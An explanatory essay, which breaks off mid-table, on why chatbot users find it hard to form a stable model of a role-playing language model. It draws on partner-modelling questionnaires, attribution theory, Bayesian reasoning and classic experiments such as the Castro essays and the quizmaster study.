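# Why users struggle to form a stable model of a role-playing language model

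## What it means to have a model of a conversational partner

People in conversation constantly predict each other. Someone who has heard a colleague grumble about late meetings expects more grumbling at the next one, and a patient who has found a doctor careful expects the doctor to be careful again. These predictions rest on guesses about what the other person is like, believes and wants. Conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT look similar, but the program behind a chatbot can speak as a patient tutor, a pirate and a hostile critic within ten minutes if a user asks it to. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have long studied how people form expectations of each other and of machines, and their terms help describe what a chatbot's user may be getting right or wrong.

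### Predicting a speaker

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict what it will do. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report from the US National Research Council, the key feature of a mental model is that a user can "run" it, trying out actions in the head before choosing one. The report deals mostly with software, but it notes that a person could have a model of somebody else's behaviour in the same sense.

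Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Person perception is forming impressions of someone's lasting character from their appearance and behaviour. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human.

Suppose a driver calls a garage and the mechanic promises her car by four o'clock. Her mental model of how garages work tells her that repairs depend on parts delivered by van, so a late delivery could delay the car. Using theory of mind, she reasons that the mechanic believes the part is on its way and wants to keep her as a customer, so he will probably call if it doesn't arrive. Through person perception, she judges him reliable because he kept to the time he gave on two earlier visits, and she leaves work at half past three.

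Suppose an automated phone line answers instead. If the driver thinks of the line as "wanting" her registration number, she is anthropomorphising it, and she will correctly predict its next question. But anthropomorphising misleads her if she also hears real regret in its "I'm so sorry about the delay" and expects the line to hurry the mechanic along.

### Partner models and how researchers measure them

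A partner model is a speaker's beliefs about what a dialogue partner can understand and do in conversation. The idea comes from research on how people talk to each other. *What Do We See in Them?* (Doyle, Clark and Cowan, 2021) describes a speaker as starting with a rough *global* partner model, which draws on stereotypes and quick cues such as accent or age. Experience with the particular partner then turns it into a more individual *local* model.

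Partner models seem to affect how people speak. In experiments that Doyle, Clark and Cowan review, people echoed a partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer rather than a human, and more when they believed the computer was basic rather than advanced. They also used more American terms with an American-accented system than with an Irish-accented one. Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* that other, similar experiments found no such effect. An inaccurate partner model can also spoil the conversation. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024) recounts earlier research on Siri and Google Assistant, in which human-sounding voices, designed personalities and marketing led users to expect more human-likeness than the assistants delivered, a mismatch the researchers called a "gulf of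 expectations".

For a long time researchers could only infer a person's partner model from changes in their speech, which may have other causes. Doyle, Clark and Cowan set out to find what these models consist of. They had 21 people ask Siri, Amazon's Alexa and a human member of the research team the same nine questions, which ranged from "How are you today?" to the square root of a three-digit number. Each participant then wrote down words for how the three partners were similar or different in communicating, and gave an opposite for each word. This produced 246 distinct pairs, such as "spontaneous/pre-programmed". The team added 155 pairs from existing questionnaires on topics such as usability, empathy and theory of mind, then cut the 401 pairs to 51 by removing duplicates and pairs with little bearing on dialogue.

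In the last step, 356 users rated the voice assistant they used most on a seven-point scale between the two words of each pair. Principal component analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, left 23 pairs in three clusters: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. The three clusters accounted for 49% of the variation in the ratings of those pairs.

The 2023 study tested this structure on new samples and dropped five more pairs. The result is the Partner Modelling Questionnaire, or PMQ, which has 18 items:

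| Dimension | Word pairs |
|---|---|
| Competence and dependability (9) | competent–incompetent, dependable–unreliable, capable–incapable, consistent–inconsistent, reliable–uncertain, expert–amateur, efficient–inefficient, precise–vague, cooperative–uncooperative |
| Human-likeness (6) | human-like–machine-like, life-like–tool-like, warm–cold, empathetic–apathetic, personal–generic, social–transactional |
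| Communicative flexibility (3) | flexible–inflexible, interpretive–literal, spontaneous–predetermined |

Respondents place their rating between the two words of each pair on a scale from one to seven, and the researcher averages the ratings within each dimension. The ratings are fairly stable over time. When 106 people completed the questionnaire three times, their total scores correlated at 0.66 between the first and second rounds, which were twelve weeks apart, and at 0.77 between the second and third, which were four weeks apart.

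They can also change quickly. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) gave the PMQ before and after a single task in which people and a voice agent took turns describing and picking out objects on a grid. The agent spoke fluently to 30 participants and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for the other 26. Ratings of competence and dependability were similar in the two groups before the task, then fell for the fluent agent and stayed the same for the hesitant one. This is compatible with the retest result, because people in the retest were rating assistants they already knew, whereas Jacka and colleagues' participants gave their first ratings before the task began, when they could have had little more than a global model.

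The Partner Modelling Questionnaire (PMQ) has gaps when applied to a chatbot that changes character. Doyle and colleagues built it for voice systems and left text chatbots such as ChatGPT to future work. It also measures flexibility less reliably than its other dimensions, though flexibility is presumably the one that a change of character affects most directly. The three flexibility items agree with each other only loosely, with a reliability coefficient between 0.47 and 0.62 across the samples, compared with 0.85 or more for competence. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues, 2024) translated the PMQ into German and Japanese and found that the questionnaire as a whole fitted both groups about equally well, but the structure of the flexibility items did not carry over directly.

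The first analysis removed "predictable/unpredictable" from the 51 pairs, and the next removed "honest/misleading" and "authentic/fake". The reasons were largely statistical, and sensible for a questionnaire about Siri, but these are the judgements one would want from a user whose chatbot has been playing a doctor. "Consistent/inconsistent" remained as a measure of competence. A user who sees a change of voice as inconsistency might therefore rate the chatbot lower on competence, while another who sees the same change as versatility might rate it higher on flexibility.

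Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to chatbots and characters. *ChatGPT Role-play Dataset* (2024) draws on partner modelling to analyse 85 conversations with ChatGPT, in which annotators labelled every utterance for the user's motives or the model's naturalness. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which surveyed users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai, measures their "mental models" through ratings of anthropomorphism, animacy, intelligence and perceived safety. This is a looser sense of the term than the one in the 1987 report. Ratings of warmth or intelligence record impressions, and neither these ratings nor the PMQ requires the user to predict what the partner will do next. In the 2023 study, PMQ scores showed no correlation with how well users felt they knew how to use the system.

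### What sits behind the chat window

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Companies turn one into a chatbot by training it further to answer requests. The *persona* is the character, manner and claimed identity in which the model speaks at a given moment. When nobody has asked for a particular persona, most chatbots speak as the *default assistant*, which is polite and informative and readily says it is an AI. *Role-play* means speaking as a character that someone has asked for or that the conversation has set up, though some researchers apply the term to everything a chatbot says, including what it says as the default assistant.

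Companies, as well as users, can ask a model to adopt a persona. Many products begin every conversation with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions usually supplied by the company running the product and often hidden from the user. A bank might use one to keep its chatbot courteous and on the subject of accounts. Each reply therefore depends on the model's training, the system prompt and the conversation so far, but the user can normally read only the conversation.

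### Stable, accurate and useful

A user's model of a partner is stable if it stays much the same from one occasion to the next, accurate if it matches what the partner is and does, and useful if it leads to good enough decisions for the purpose at hand. These properties are separate, and home heating is the classic example.

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people at length about how they set their thermostats and found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap, and turning it further releases more heat. The valve theory is wrong for an ordinary furnace, yet Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held it. In later research, over a third of people still thought that a higher setting heats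 a house faster, according to the Times-Enterprise news report *Many people have no idea how to use their thermostats*.

Somebody can hold the valve theory of the thermostat for life because daily experience rarely contradicts it. On most days the theory is useful, since a person who feels cold turns the dial up and the house gets warm. But the theory is wrong, and it occasionally wastes heat. A person who comes home to a freezing house might set the dial to 30 degrees to warm it faster. The room reaches 20 degrees no sooner than it would have with the dial at 20, and then keeps heating until somebody notices.

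Norman wrote in the 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* that people's models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)", as long as they work. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. Most had used several calculators and mixed up their features. They pressed the CLEAR button repeatedly, even on machines that did not need clearing, and some freely called their habits superstition. A cautious habit like this can make up for a poor model, and Norman thought it sensible. Extra presses take almost no effort, work on every calculator and spare the user from keeping track of what the machine still holds in memory.

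*Mental models*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Irvine, distinguishes a functional model, which is good enough for everyday use, from a structural one, which a person needs when something breaks down and which is hard to learn from use alone. Stability is not necessarily the goal. A user who changes their mind about a chatbot after every reply has an unstable model, but if the chatbot's behaviour really did change each time, the revisions made the model more accurate.

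### One evening, one chatbot

A user asks a chatbot to reword an email to a landlord about a deposit, and the default assistant produces a tidy draft. The user then pastes in a short story and tells the chatbot to be a savage editor. It calls the opening lifeless and says to cut the first page. Next, to try out some dialogue, the user has the chatbot play a ship's doctor from the story, who diagnoses and prescribes with complete assurance. Later that night, in the same conversation, the user asks a question unrelated to the story. They have been taking ibuprofen since the morning for a bad back, they also take tablets for high blood pressure, and they want to know whether another dose of ibuprofen tonight is safe.

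None of these requests is unusual. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 825,000 ChatGPT interactions that 300 users donated, and finds that people use it for a widening range of purposes, with substantial growth in health and mental health. Role-play was thought common enough to include in a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), alongside practical tasks and emotional support. It is harder to know how often a user talks to a fictional doctor and asks about a real symptom in the same evening.

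What a user expects of the last answer depends on which voice they take to be their partner. A user who chooses the most recent voice, the ship's doctor, will expect his confidence and perhaps his medicine. One who was impressed by the editor may expect the unwelcome truth, reasoning that a partner who was so hard on the story has no reason to be soft about the ibuprofen. A third user, who thinks the real partner is the one who fixed the email and the other voices were roles it played, will expect a plain, careful reply that mentions the blood pressure tablets and suggests asking a pharmacist.

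Any of these models could be stable, since the user may have held it for months. Which one is accurate depends on how chatbots behave after a stretch of role-play. How accurate it needs to be depends on what the user wants, since a wrong guess about the ibuprofen could do much more harm than a wrong guess about the ship's doctor, which only spoils a line of dialogue. Another user has no settled view of the partner, and so opens a new conversation, writes that the question is real and asks it there. This is the closest thing a chatbot has to a full reset, although it may not clear everything in products that carry memories from one chat to the next.

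## What a requested role reveals about the one who plays it

If a user expects blunt advice about ibuprofen because the model was blunt about a story while playing a savage editor, they are using its behaviour to infer a disposition, meaning a lasting trait, attitude or tendency that shows in behaviour across occasions. But the user asked for the savagery, which complicates the inference. In the 1960s, social psychologists began working out how much an act should count as evidence about the actor when the situation called for it, and later researchers expressed their answers mathematically.

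### From an act to a disposition

Edward Jones and Keith Davis published correspondent inference theory in 1965. An inference is "correspondent" when the same word fits the act and the person, as when an observer sees a man behave rudely and decides that he is rude. Jones and Davis wanted to work out when an observer can justifiably make such an inference. Under their rule, the law of noncommon effects, the observer considers the effects of the chosen act that the rejected options would not have had. If a woman takes a job by the sea over an inland job with the same pay and hours, she probably likes the coast. If the job by the sea instead pays double, her choice is much weaker evidence that she likes the coast, because the money would also explain it.

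An observer also learns little about a person from an act that almost anyone would perform. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, describes the theory as a standard for deciding which behaviours justify a conclusion the observer would not have assumed anyway.

Harold Kelley extended the rule in 1967 into the discounting principle, which holds that observers should not attribute an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is present. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) explains the principle with a balloon. A balloon that climbs fast in still air probably contains helium, but on a windy day the wind might have lifted it. The windy-day balloon may still contain helium, but its climb is no longer good evidence either way, so the observer should fall back on whatever they believed before it rose. Similarly, a chatbot that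 plays a savage editor on request may or may not be blunt at other times.

Cognitive scientists later gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form. Planning starts from a goal and produces actions: somebody who wants coffee walks to the kitchen. In *inverse planning*, an approach that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed into a model of theory of mind, the observer sees the walk to the kitchen and works back to the wish for coffee. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule as:

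P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the action. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, multiplied by how probable the goal seemed beforehand. To estimate the first term on the right, the observer needs some idea of what a person with a given goal would do. The model assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals well, which *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) calls the principle of rationality. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's version also represents beliefs as probabilities, so it can explain why somebody walks to a kitchen that has run out of coffee. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can closely match how people infer beliefs, preferences, habits and intelligence from someone's actions,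 and a single action can shift an observer's estimate.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* notes that nearly everyone attributes beliefs, desires and moral qualities even to simple geometric shapes in an animation. The paper's title refers to how a performer chooses behaviour that will lead an audience to infer a particular goal. Theatregoers who watch an actor plot a murder work out what the character wants, but they don't call the police, because the play better explains why the actor is saying these things.

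A user can treat the savage editor the same way. Several goals would explain a reply that calls the opening lifeless, such as hurting the writer, improving the story regardless of the writer's feelings, or doing what the user asked. Once the user remembers the request, the last goal is enough to explain the harshness. Attributing a goal here is a way to predict the next reply, so the reasoning works whether or not a language model wants anything.

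### Astronauts and submariners

Jones and Davis had already tested part of this logic with Kenneth Gergen in 1961. Participants saw one of four recordings of a man at a job interview. In two of them, he was applying to be a submariner, a job that called for somebody outgoing because it meant living close to many people for a long time. In the other two, he was applying to be an astronaut, which then called for somebody who liked being alone because it meant spending days by himself in a small capsule. The applicant and the participants both knew what the job required.

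For each job, the man sounded outgoing in one recording ("I would like to be a salesman") and solitary in the other ("I don't go out much"). Participants then judged what he was really like. The textbook section *6.2 Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution* reports their judgements as the percentage of outgoing answers they thought he would give if he were telling the complete truth:

| Job | He said he was outgoing | He said he was solitary |
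|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 91 | 71 |
| Submariner | 71 | 45 |

The two applicants who scored 71 were *in role*, meaning that they described themselves as the job required. One claimed to be outgoing and the other solitary, so participants seem to have almost completely disregarded what they said, and 71 may be close to what participants would have guessed about anyone. The *out-of-role* applicants, who said the opposite of what the job required, scored 91 and 45. Participants apparently reasoned that a man who says he dislikes company while applying to live in a submarine must mean it.

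The same reasoning applies outside job interviews. According to the textbook, a politician who supports a cause before a hostile audience seems more committed than one who makes the same speech to supporters.

In 1972 Messick and Reeder tried to extend the finding in another experiment. Calder (1974), in *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior*, objected that they had mixed up how a person performed a role with which occupation the person had. Calder presented evidence that occupation alone could have produced their results, and concluded that both factors probably affect what observers infer.

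Calder's criticism is weaker against the 1961 experiment, which paired each job with both kinds of statement. An observer judging by occupation alone would presumably have guessed that a would-be astronaut was solitary, but participants rated the astronaut who sounded outgoing as the most outgoing of the four. The objection still matters for role-play. A user who asks for a ship's doctor may assume the model has medical knowledge before it has written a line, because the label "doctor" suggests it.

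*Role Performance and Person Perception* (Colomy and Rhoades, 1983) raised a broader challenge. In its experiment, in-role behaviour was about as informative as out-of-role behaviour, and neither was consistently more so. Colomy and Rhoades worked in the interactionist tradition in sociology, which treats a role as something people partly make up as they go along. They argued that sorting behaviour into in-role and out-of-role is too crude, because people also recognise informal types within a role. For example, two nurses can both do everything the job requires while one is the joker of the ward and the other is the stickler. Their patients learn a good deal about each without seeing either break a rule.

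This is compatible with the astronaut result if some roles allow more choice than others. Every sensible applicant interviewing for a submarine crew has reason to give the same answer, whereas a nurse on a ward can behave in many acceptable ways. Whether an act fits the role is then only a rough guide to what it reveals about the person. A more exact test is whether people with a given disposition would behave differently in that situation from people without it.

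### The arithmetic of a request

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this test precise. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, applies it to attitudes, and the same formula works for any disposition:

odds after the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | has the disposition) ÷ P(behaviour | lacks it)

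The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. Behaviour is *diagnostic* of a disposition if it is more likely from a partner who has the disposition than from one who lacks it, which gives a ratio above 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user wants to know whether a chatbot is warm, meaning that it tends to reply warmly when nobody has told it how to behave. The user has no idea at the start, so the probability is 0.5. A warm chatbot gives a warm reply unprompted with probability 0.8, and one that is not warm does so with probability 0.3. The user says hello and gets a warm reply. The probability that the chatbot is warm is now (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.73.

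Now suppose the user had first typed "be warm and encouraging". Almost any modern chatbot can do this, so the probabilities of a warm reply become 0.95 for a warm system and 0.93 for one that isn't. The same reply then raises the user's estimate that the system is warm from 0.5 to just 0.51.

| What the user knows | Warm reply if warm | Warm reply if not warm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of warmth afterwards |
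|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for warmth | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| The user asked for warmth | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| A hidden request is as likely as not | 0.875 | 0.615 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| The user asked for coldness | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The request makes the reply nearly worthless as evidence because a performer who lacks the requested trait becomes almost as likely to display it as one who has it. A poor actor's performance would be somewhat better evidence. If waiters who are not warm could manage warmth on request only 60% of the time, a warm performance would raise the estimated probability that a waiter is warm to 0.61. The better a performer is at playing any part, the less each part reveals about the performer's own disposition, and language models are very good at this.

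The bottom row of the table, a warm reply to a user who asked for coldness, is the chatbot's version of the outgoing astronaut. Even a warm system is unlikely to reply this way, but it is four times as likely to do so as a system that isn't warm. The reply is therefore better evidence of warmth than the unprompted reply.

A company may have written "be warm and encouraging" into the system prompt, where the user cannot read it. If the user thinks this is as likely as not, each probability is the average of the first two rows, and the estimate after one warm reply is 0.59. This falls between 0.51 and 0.73 because the user doesn't know how much to discount the warmth. The reply also raises the probability of a hidden request from 0.5 to 0.63, because warm replies are more common when somebody has asked for them.

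More conversation does little to help. Suppose the user receives five warm replies in a row, and any hidden request for warmth covers all five. If the user knew that nobody had requested warmth, these replies would make it more than 99% probable that the system is warm (treating each reply as separate evidence). When a hidden request is possible, that probability is only 61%, and the probability that the request exists rises to 82%. The user has learned mostly about the instructions, so they can predict quite well that the sixth reply will be warm but still have little idea how the same model would behave in another company's product.

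A request can be evidence of the actor's disposition even when the user knows about it. According to Jennings, assigned behaviour is uninformative only if two conditions both hold. The request must be equally compelling whatever the actor's disposition, which is very nearly true in the second row of the table, and the requester must have made it without regard to that disposition. A debate coach might assign the case for higher taxes to a student who already believes in them, in which case the assignment is a clue to the student's views. A company that wants a warm companion app might likewise choose a model that was already warm. A user who asks a familiar chatbot to play a pirate is usually choosing the part for fun, so the choice is weak evidence about the chatbot.

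### Whether people reason like this

Forsyth tested the formula on 221 psychology students. They first estimated, on average, that about 59 out of 100 students were for seatbelts and 26 against. Each then read an essay on seatbelts, supposedly by another student, and learned whether the writer had chosen a side or been assigned one.

An assigned essay in favour of seatbelts raised the students' average estimate of the probability that its writer favoured them from 60% to 66.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. The assigned essay against seatbelts had a much larger effect, raising the estimate that its writer opposed them from 26% to 54%. The students evidently didn't think the assignment fully determined what the writer wrote. They rated the assigned writer's freedom to choose a side at 3.3 on a nine-point scale, which is low but well above the bottom. They also thought an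 opponent of seatbelts was more likely than a supporter to write the essay against them, even on assignment.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.58 with the attitudes that students attributed to the writer, so it captured the general pattern but left most of the variation unexplained. It also cannot show that 54% was the right answer, because it takes the students' probabilities as given. Observers often discount less than the facts justify, and psychologists have argued for decades about how much of a mistake this is. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the 'Bias' in 'The Correspondence Bias'*, argue that researchers had been judging people by the wrong standard, which assumes that situations and dispositions completely determine behaviour. Because behaviour is less certain than that, observers can reasonably infer a little about a person even from constrained behaviour.

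Some evidence also suggests that people discount by degrees. *Blame the Player and the Game* describes a "Bucket-Toss" task in which experimenters could separately vary the pressure from the situation and from the person's disposition. As one became stronger, participants gradually changed how much they attributed to the other, in a roughly symmetrical way. Chatbot users may be able to make the same adjustment when they know what they asked for, but they lack the information to do so when the system prompt is hidden.

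### What still shows through

Requests rarely specify everything, and performers rarely deliver exactly what somebody requested. Jennings' model uses the second fact. It places attitudes and essays on a scale from strongly against (−4) to strongly in favour (4), and supposes that an assigned writer will compromise between their own view and the assignment:

expected position of the essay = a × (1 − s) + p × s

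An essay written to defend a requested position reveals some of the writer's own attitude unless the request was so strong that nobody could have resisted it. In that case, the essay reveals nothing about the writer's attitude.

Because of this leak, an essay in favour of something can suggest that its writer is against it. Suppose a teacher puts strong pressure on a student (*s* = 0.75) to argue moderately in favour, at position 2. If the essay comes out at exactly 2, the model's best estimate of the student's attitude is 0.72, slightly in favour. If the essay is more enthusiastic than the teacher requested, at 3, the estimate rises to 2.16. If the student produces a half-hearted 1, the estimate falls to −0.72, and the observer should conclude that the student is probably against the position the essay supports. With weak pressure (*s* = 0.25), the same half-hearted essay would suggest an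 attitude of 0.56, because a student who felt free to argue the other way and didn't is probably mildly in favour.

The user in the evening's example asked for a savage editor and got one, which gave them little reason to change what they expected of the model's medical advice. If they had asked for savagery and got "the opening might benefit from a little tightening", they would have had some evidence that the model tends to be polite. If they had asked for gentle notes and got savagery, they would have had better grounds for expecting bluntness about the ibuprofen.

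A half-hearted performance may also mean that the performer cannot do any better. Jennings' model does not separate reluctance from inability, and a user would often struggle to do so too. An observer can learn much more about ability from a successful performance than from a failed one. If a character speaks fluent French, the model behind it must be able to produce fluent French, because a request to speak the language does not provide the ability. Failure is harder to interpret because a capable performer can fail on purpose, as when a strong chess player deliberately loses. If a ship's doctor bungles a diagnosis, the model may lack the medical knowledge, or it may be accurately portraying a doctor from 1790.

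A model playing a role can fake confidence more easily than knowledge. A user who asks for a ship's doctor is asking for someone who sounds sure, so the doctor's confidence is almost no evidence that he is right. If he correctly mentions, without prompting, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that is some evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, provided the user can check it. It does not show that the model will volunteer the warning later, when the user asks on their own behalf.

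The parts of a performance that nobody requested generally reveal more about the performer, as the law of noncommon effects would suggest. A request to "play a savage editor" calls for harsh criticism, but it leaves open whether the editor attacks the writer as well as the prose, or admits that one scene works. If the editor is scrupulously fair in several different stories, and other harsh characters are fair too, a user might reasonably begin to suspect a tendency that extends beyond the editor. A single performance is much weaker evidence, since the model may just have learned that good editors talk that way.

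Each time the chatbot plays a part on request, the user has better reason to think that it will play the next one. A user who has learned that the chatbot is savage when asked and polite otherwise knows an if-then signature, a stable pattern in how its behaviour varies. The user can then predict its replies without deciding whether it is "really" savage.

Refusals show where this pattern stops. Like the outgoing astronaut, a chatbot that has played pirates, critics and murderers all evening and then declines a request has departed from what the situation called for. The user can conclude that something outweighed the request, but cannot tell from the refusal alone what it was. A bank's chatbot may decline to talk like a pirate because of its system prompt, while the same model would do so elsewhere. A refusal that recurs across several companies' products built on one model is better evidence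 of a limit in the model itself, since those products are less likely to share the same hidden instruction.

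## Why observers read the role as the character

Observers often treat a requested performance as strong evidence about the performer, when it is only weak evidence. Psychologists call this the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer a matching disposition from behaviour that the situation explains. Many also call it the fundamental attribution error, though strictly that name refers to the broader claim that people generally underestimate how much situations affect behaviour.

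### Essays about Castro

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that did not turn out as its designers expected. Correspondent inference theory implies that observers should learn nothing about a speaker's views from an opinion the speaker was required to express. Jones and Harris tested this in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). They gave 51 Duke University students a short essay that either defended or attacked Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's exam answer. Some participants learned that the writer had chosen a side, and others that the exam question had assigned it. Participants then responded to ten statements about Castro the way they thought the writer honestly would. Scores could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour), and the participants' own views averaged 32.

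If an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's views, participants should have given both assigned writers the same score. They didn't, and a second experiment with new participants produced much the same pattern:

| Experiment | How the writer got the side | Defended Castro | Attacked Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chosen | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First | Assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
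| Second | Chosen | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second | Assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Participants clearly took the assignment into account, because in both experiments it halved the gap between the two writers. But half the gap remained.

Jones and Harris designed the second experiment to rule out the possibility that participants in the first had not noticed the essay was assigned, or had not believed that a teacher would assign it. This time the essay was the opening statement for a college debate, where people routinely defend positions they reject. Participants who read the assigned defence of Castro rated the writer's freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood the situation. Some participants also had to write an assigned essay of their own before judging anyone else's, which should have reminded them how little such an essay can reveal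 about its writer's views, but this made no systematic difference to their judgments.

A few participants in the second experiment read a balanced essay instead. Like the would-be astronaut who says he loves company, a writer who is told to attack Castro but produces a balanced essay has gone against what the situation called for, and so ought to look like a supporter. Participants rated this writer's support for Castro at about 40, no higher than that of the writer who defended Castro as told. They gave 33 to a writer who produced the balanced essay when told to defend Castro, well above the 23.7 they gave to the writer who attacked Castro as told. In both comparisons, participants gave more weight to the content of the essay than to whether the writer had followed the instruction.

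Jones and Harris wondered whether the essays were too good for readers to believe someone had written them without conviction. In a third experiment, participants therefore heard a recording in which the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments about racial segregation before giving his speech. The side he took still strongly affected what participants thought he believed, whether or not he had chosen it.

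Participants disagreed more than the averages show. In the first experiment, scores for the assigned defence of Castro had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the other three essays. Jones and Harris concluded that some participants had largely trusted the essay while others had discounted it almost completely. Two people can apparently read the same essay, know about the same instruction and still form quite different views of the writer.

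The basic result is easy to reproduce. Psychology teachers at Carleton College have run a version of the experiment with essays on school vouchers for more than 20 years, and most of their students think the writers favour the side they were assigned.

### An unfair quiz

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz found a similar bias in judgements of ability in 1977. They paired participants and randomly assigned one to be the questioner and the other the contestant in a general knowledge quiz. In 24 pairs, the questioner made up the questions, while in a comparison group the questioner read out questions somebody else had prepared.

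Quiz questioners who write their own questions have an advantage because they can choose topics they know without revealing what they don't know. 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings* reports that contestants answered about four in ten questions correctly and afterwards rated the questioner as more knowledgeable than themselves. Observers who watched a re-enactment also rated the questioner as more knowledgeable. The questioners, who knew how they had come up with the questions, did not rate their own knowledge higher than the contestant's.

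Some of this has other explanations. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) proposes that contestants were being modest, as people generally are when comparing themselves with someone they have just met. That could explain the contestants' ratings but hardly those of observers, who were not rating themselves. In *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, Walker, Christenfeld and Vul defend the observers' judgements as reasonable, because an observer has watched one person miss most of the questions and may not know that most contestants would have done equally badly.

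A fictional doctor has the same advantage as someone who chooses the questions in a quiz. The ship's doctor in a story diagnoses the illness that the plot requires, so no patient exposes a gap in his knowledge. A user who is impressed by him has seen him tested only on subjects that suited him.

### Why correction falls short

Daniel Gilbert and others explain the essay result as a judgment made in two steps. On their account, an observer first notices what somebody is doing, such as defending Castro, and almost automatically takes it as a sign of what the person is like. The observer then adjusts for the situation by recalling that the debate coach assigned the side. This adjustment takes more effort than the first inference, so observers often adjust too little or not at all. The halved gaps in the Castro experiments look like the result of an adjustment that stopped early.

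If the account is right, anything that affects how carefully people think should also affect the bias. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, describe two experiments that provide some evidence for this. In the first, Forgas put people into a happy or a sad mood before they judged the writers of essays on French nuclear testing. When the writer had been assigned the unpopular side, happy readers inferred more about the writer's attitude from the essay and sad readers inferred less. This fits the account if sadness makes people more careful, although mood might have acted in some other way. In the second, students read about a character having a bad day and tended to blame the character. Students who had first watched a video about the power of social influences put more of the blame on circumstances.

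Gilbert and Malone treat incomplete correction as one of four causes of the bias. Another is that observers may not know about the situation, like a user who cannot see a system prompt. A third is that they may know about it but have unrealistic expectations of its effects. For example, a spectator can see that a gym is badly lit and still underestimate how many free throws a basketball player will miss because of it. The fourth, which they call inflated categorisation, is that knowing about the situation can change how the behaviour itself looks. If an observer knows that somebody is facing an ordeal, an ambiguous expression may look like anxiety, and the observer then counts the apparent anxiety as evidence of an anxious personality.

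These causes call for different remedies. Publishing a system prompt would help a user who did not know it existed, but would do little for one who knows about the request and is too tired and absorbed in a story to correct for it.

### Heroes and villains

Actors are probably the closest human equivalent to a model playing a character. Television viewers know that actors' lines are scripted. Even so, *The fundamental attribution error in attributing fictional figures' characteristics to the actors* (Tal-Or and Papirman, 2007) reports two studies in which viewers tended to attribute a character's behaviour to the actor's personality. In the second study, the strength of this tendency was related to how absorbed in the story viewers said they had been.

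Viewers in the second study who saw the same actor play two opposite characters were no less inclined to attribute a character's traits to the actor, even though the actor could hardly have both personalities. The scene they had watched last determined which traits they attributed. If chatbot users reason in the same way, someone who has just finished talking to the ship's doctor will expect the chatbot to answer the question about ibuprofen with the doctor's confidence, even if it played the savage editor earlier in the evening. Their model of the chatbot would then change with every new character.

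Tukachinsky (2019), in *Playing a bad character but endorsing a good cause*, tested whether an impression formed from a role affects how people respond to the actor outside the drama. Participants watched an actor play either a hero or a villain, then saw the same actor in a public service announcement. Those who had seen the villain rated the actor's personality less positively, felt a weaker personal bond with the actor and listed more negative thoughts about the announcement.

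Viewers may have known that the villainy was scripted and still felt some dislike carried over from the character, much as people avoid a food that once made them ill even when they know it was not to blame. The practical effect could be the same whether a chatbot user believes the role reveals the chatbot's character or only feels a similar leftover dislike. For example, the user might be less receptive to advice to see a pharmacist after the chatbot has spent an hour playing a poisoner.

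### A robot's opinion on medical marijuana

Edwards and Edwards tested whether the bias extends to machines. They recruited 267 American adults online and excluded those who failed an audio or attention check or who opposed legal medical marijuana, which left 231. Each participant watched a video, about a minute long, in which either a graduate research assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, argued for or against legalising medical marijuana. The two speeches differed only in the words that reversed their meaning, such as "should" and "should not". Participants learned that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it, and then rated what the speaker "truly believes" from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

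| Speaker | How the speaker got the side | Spoke in favour | Spoke against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

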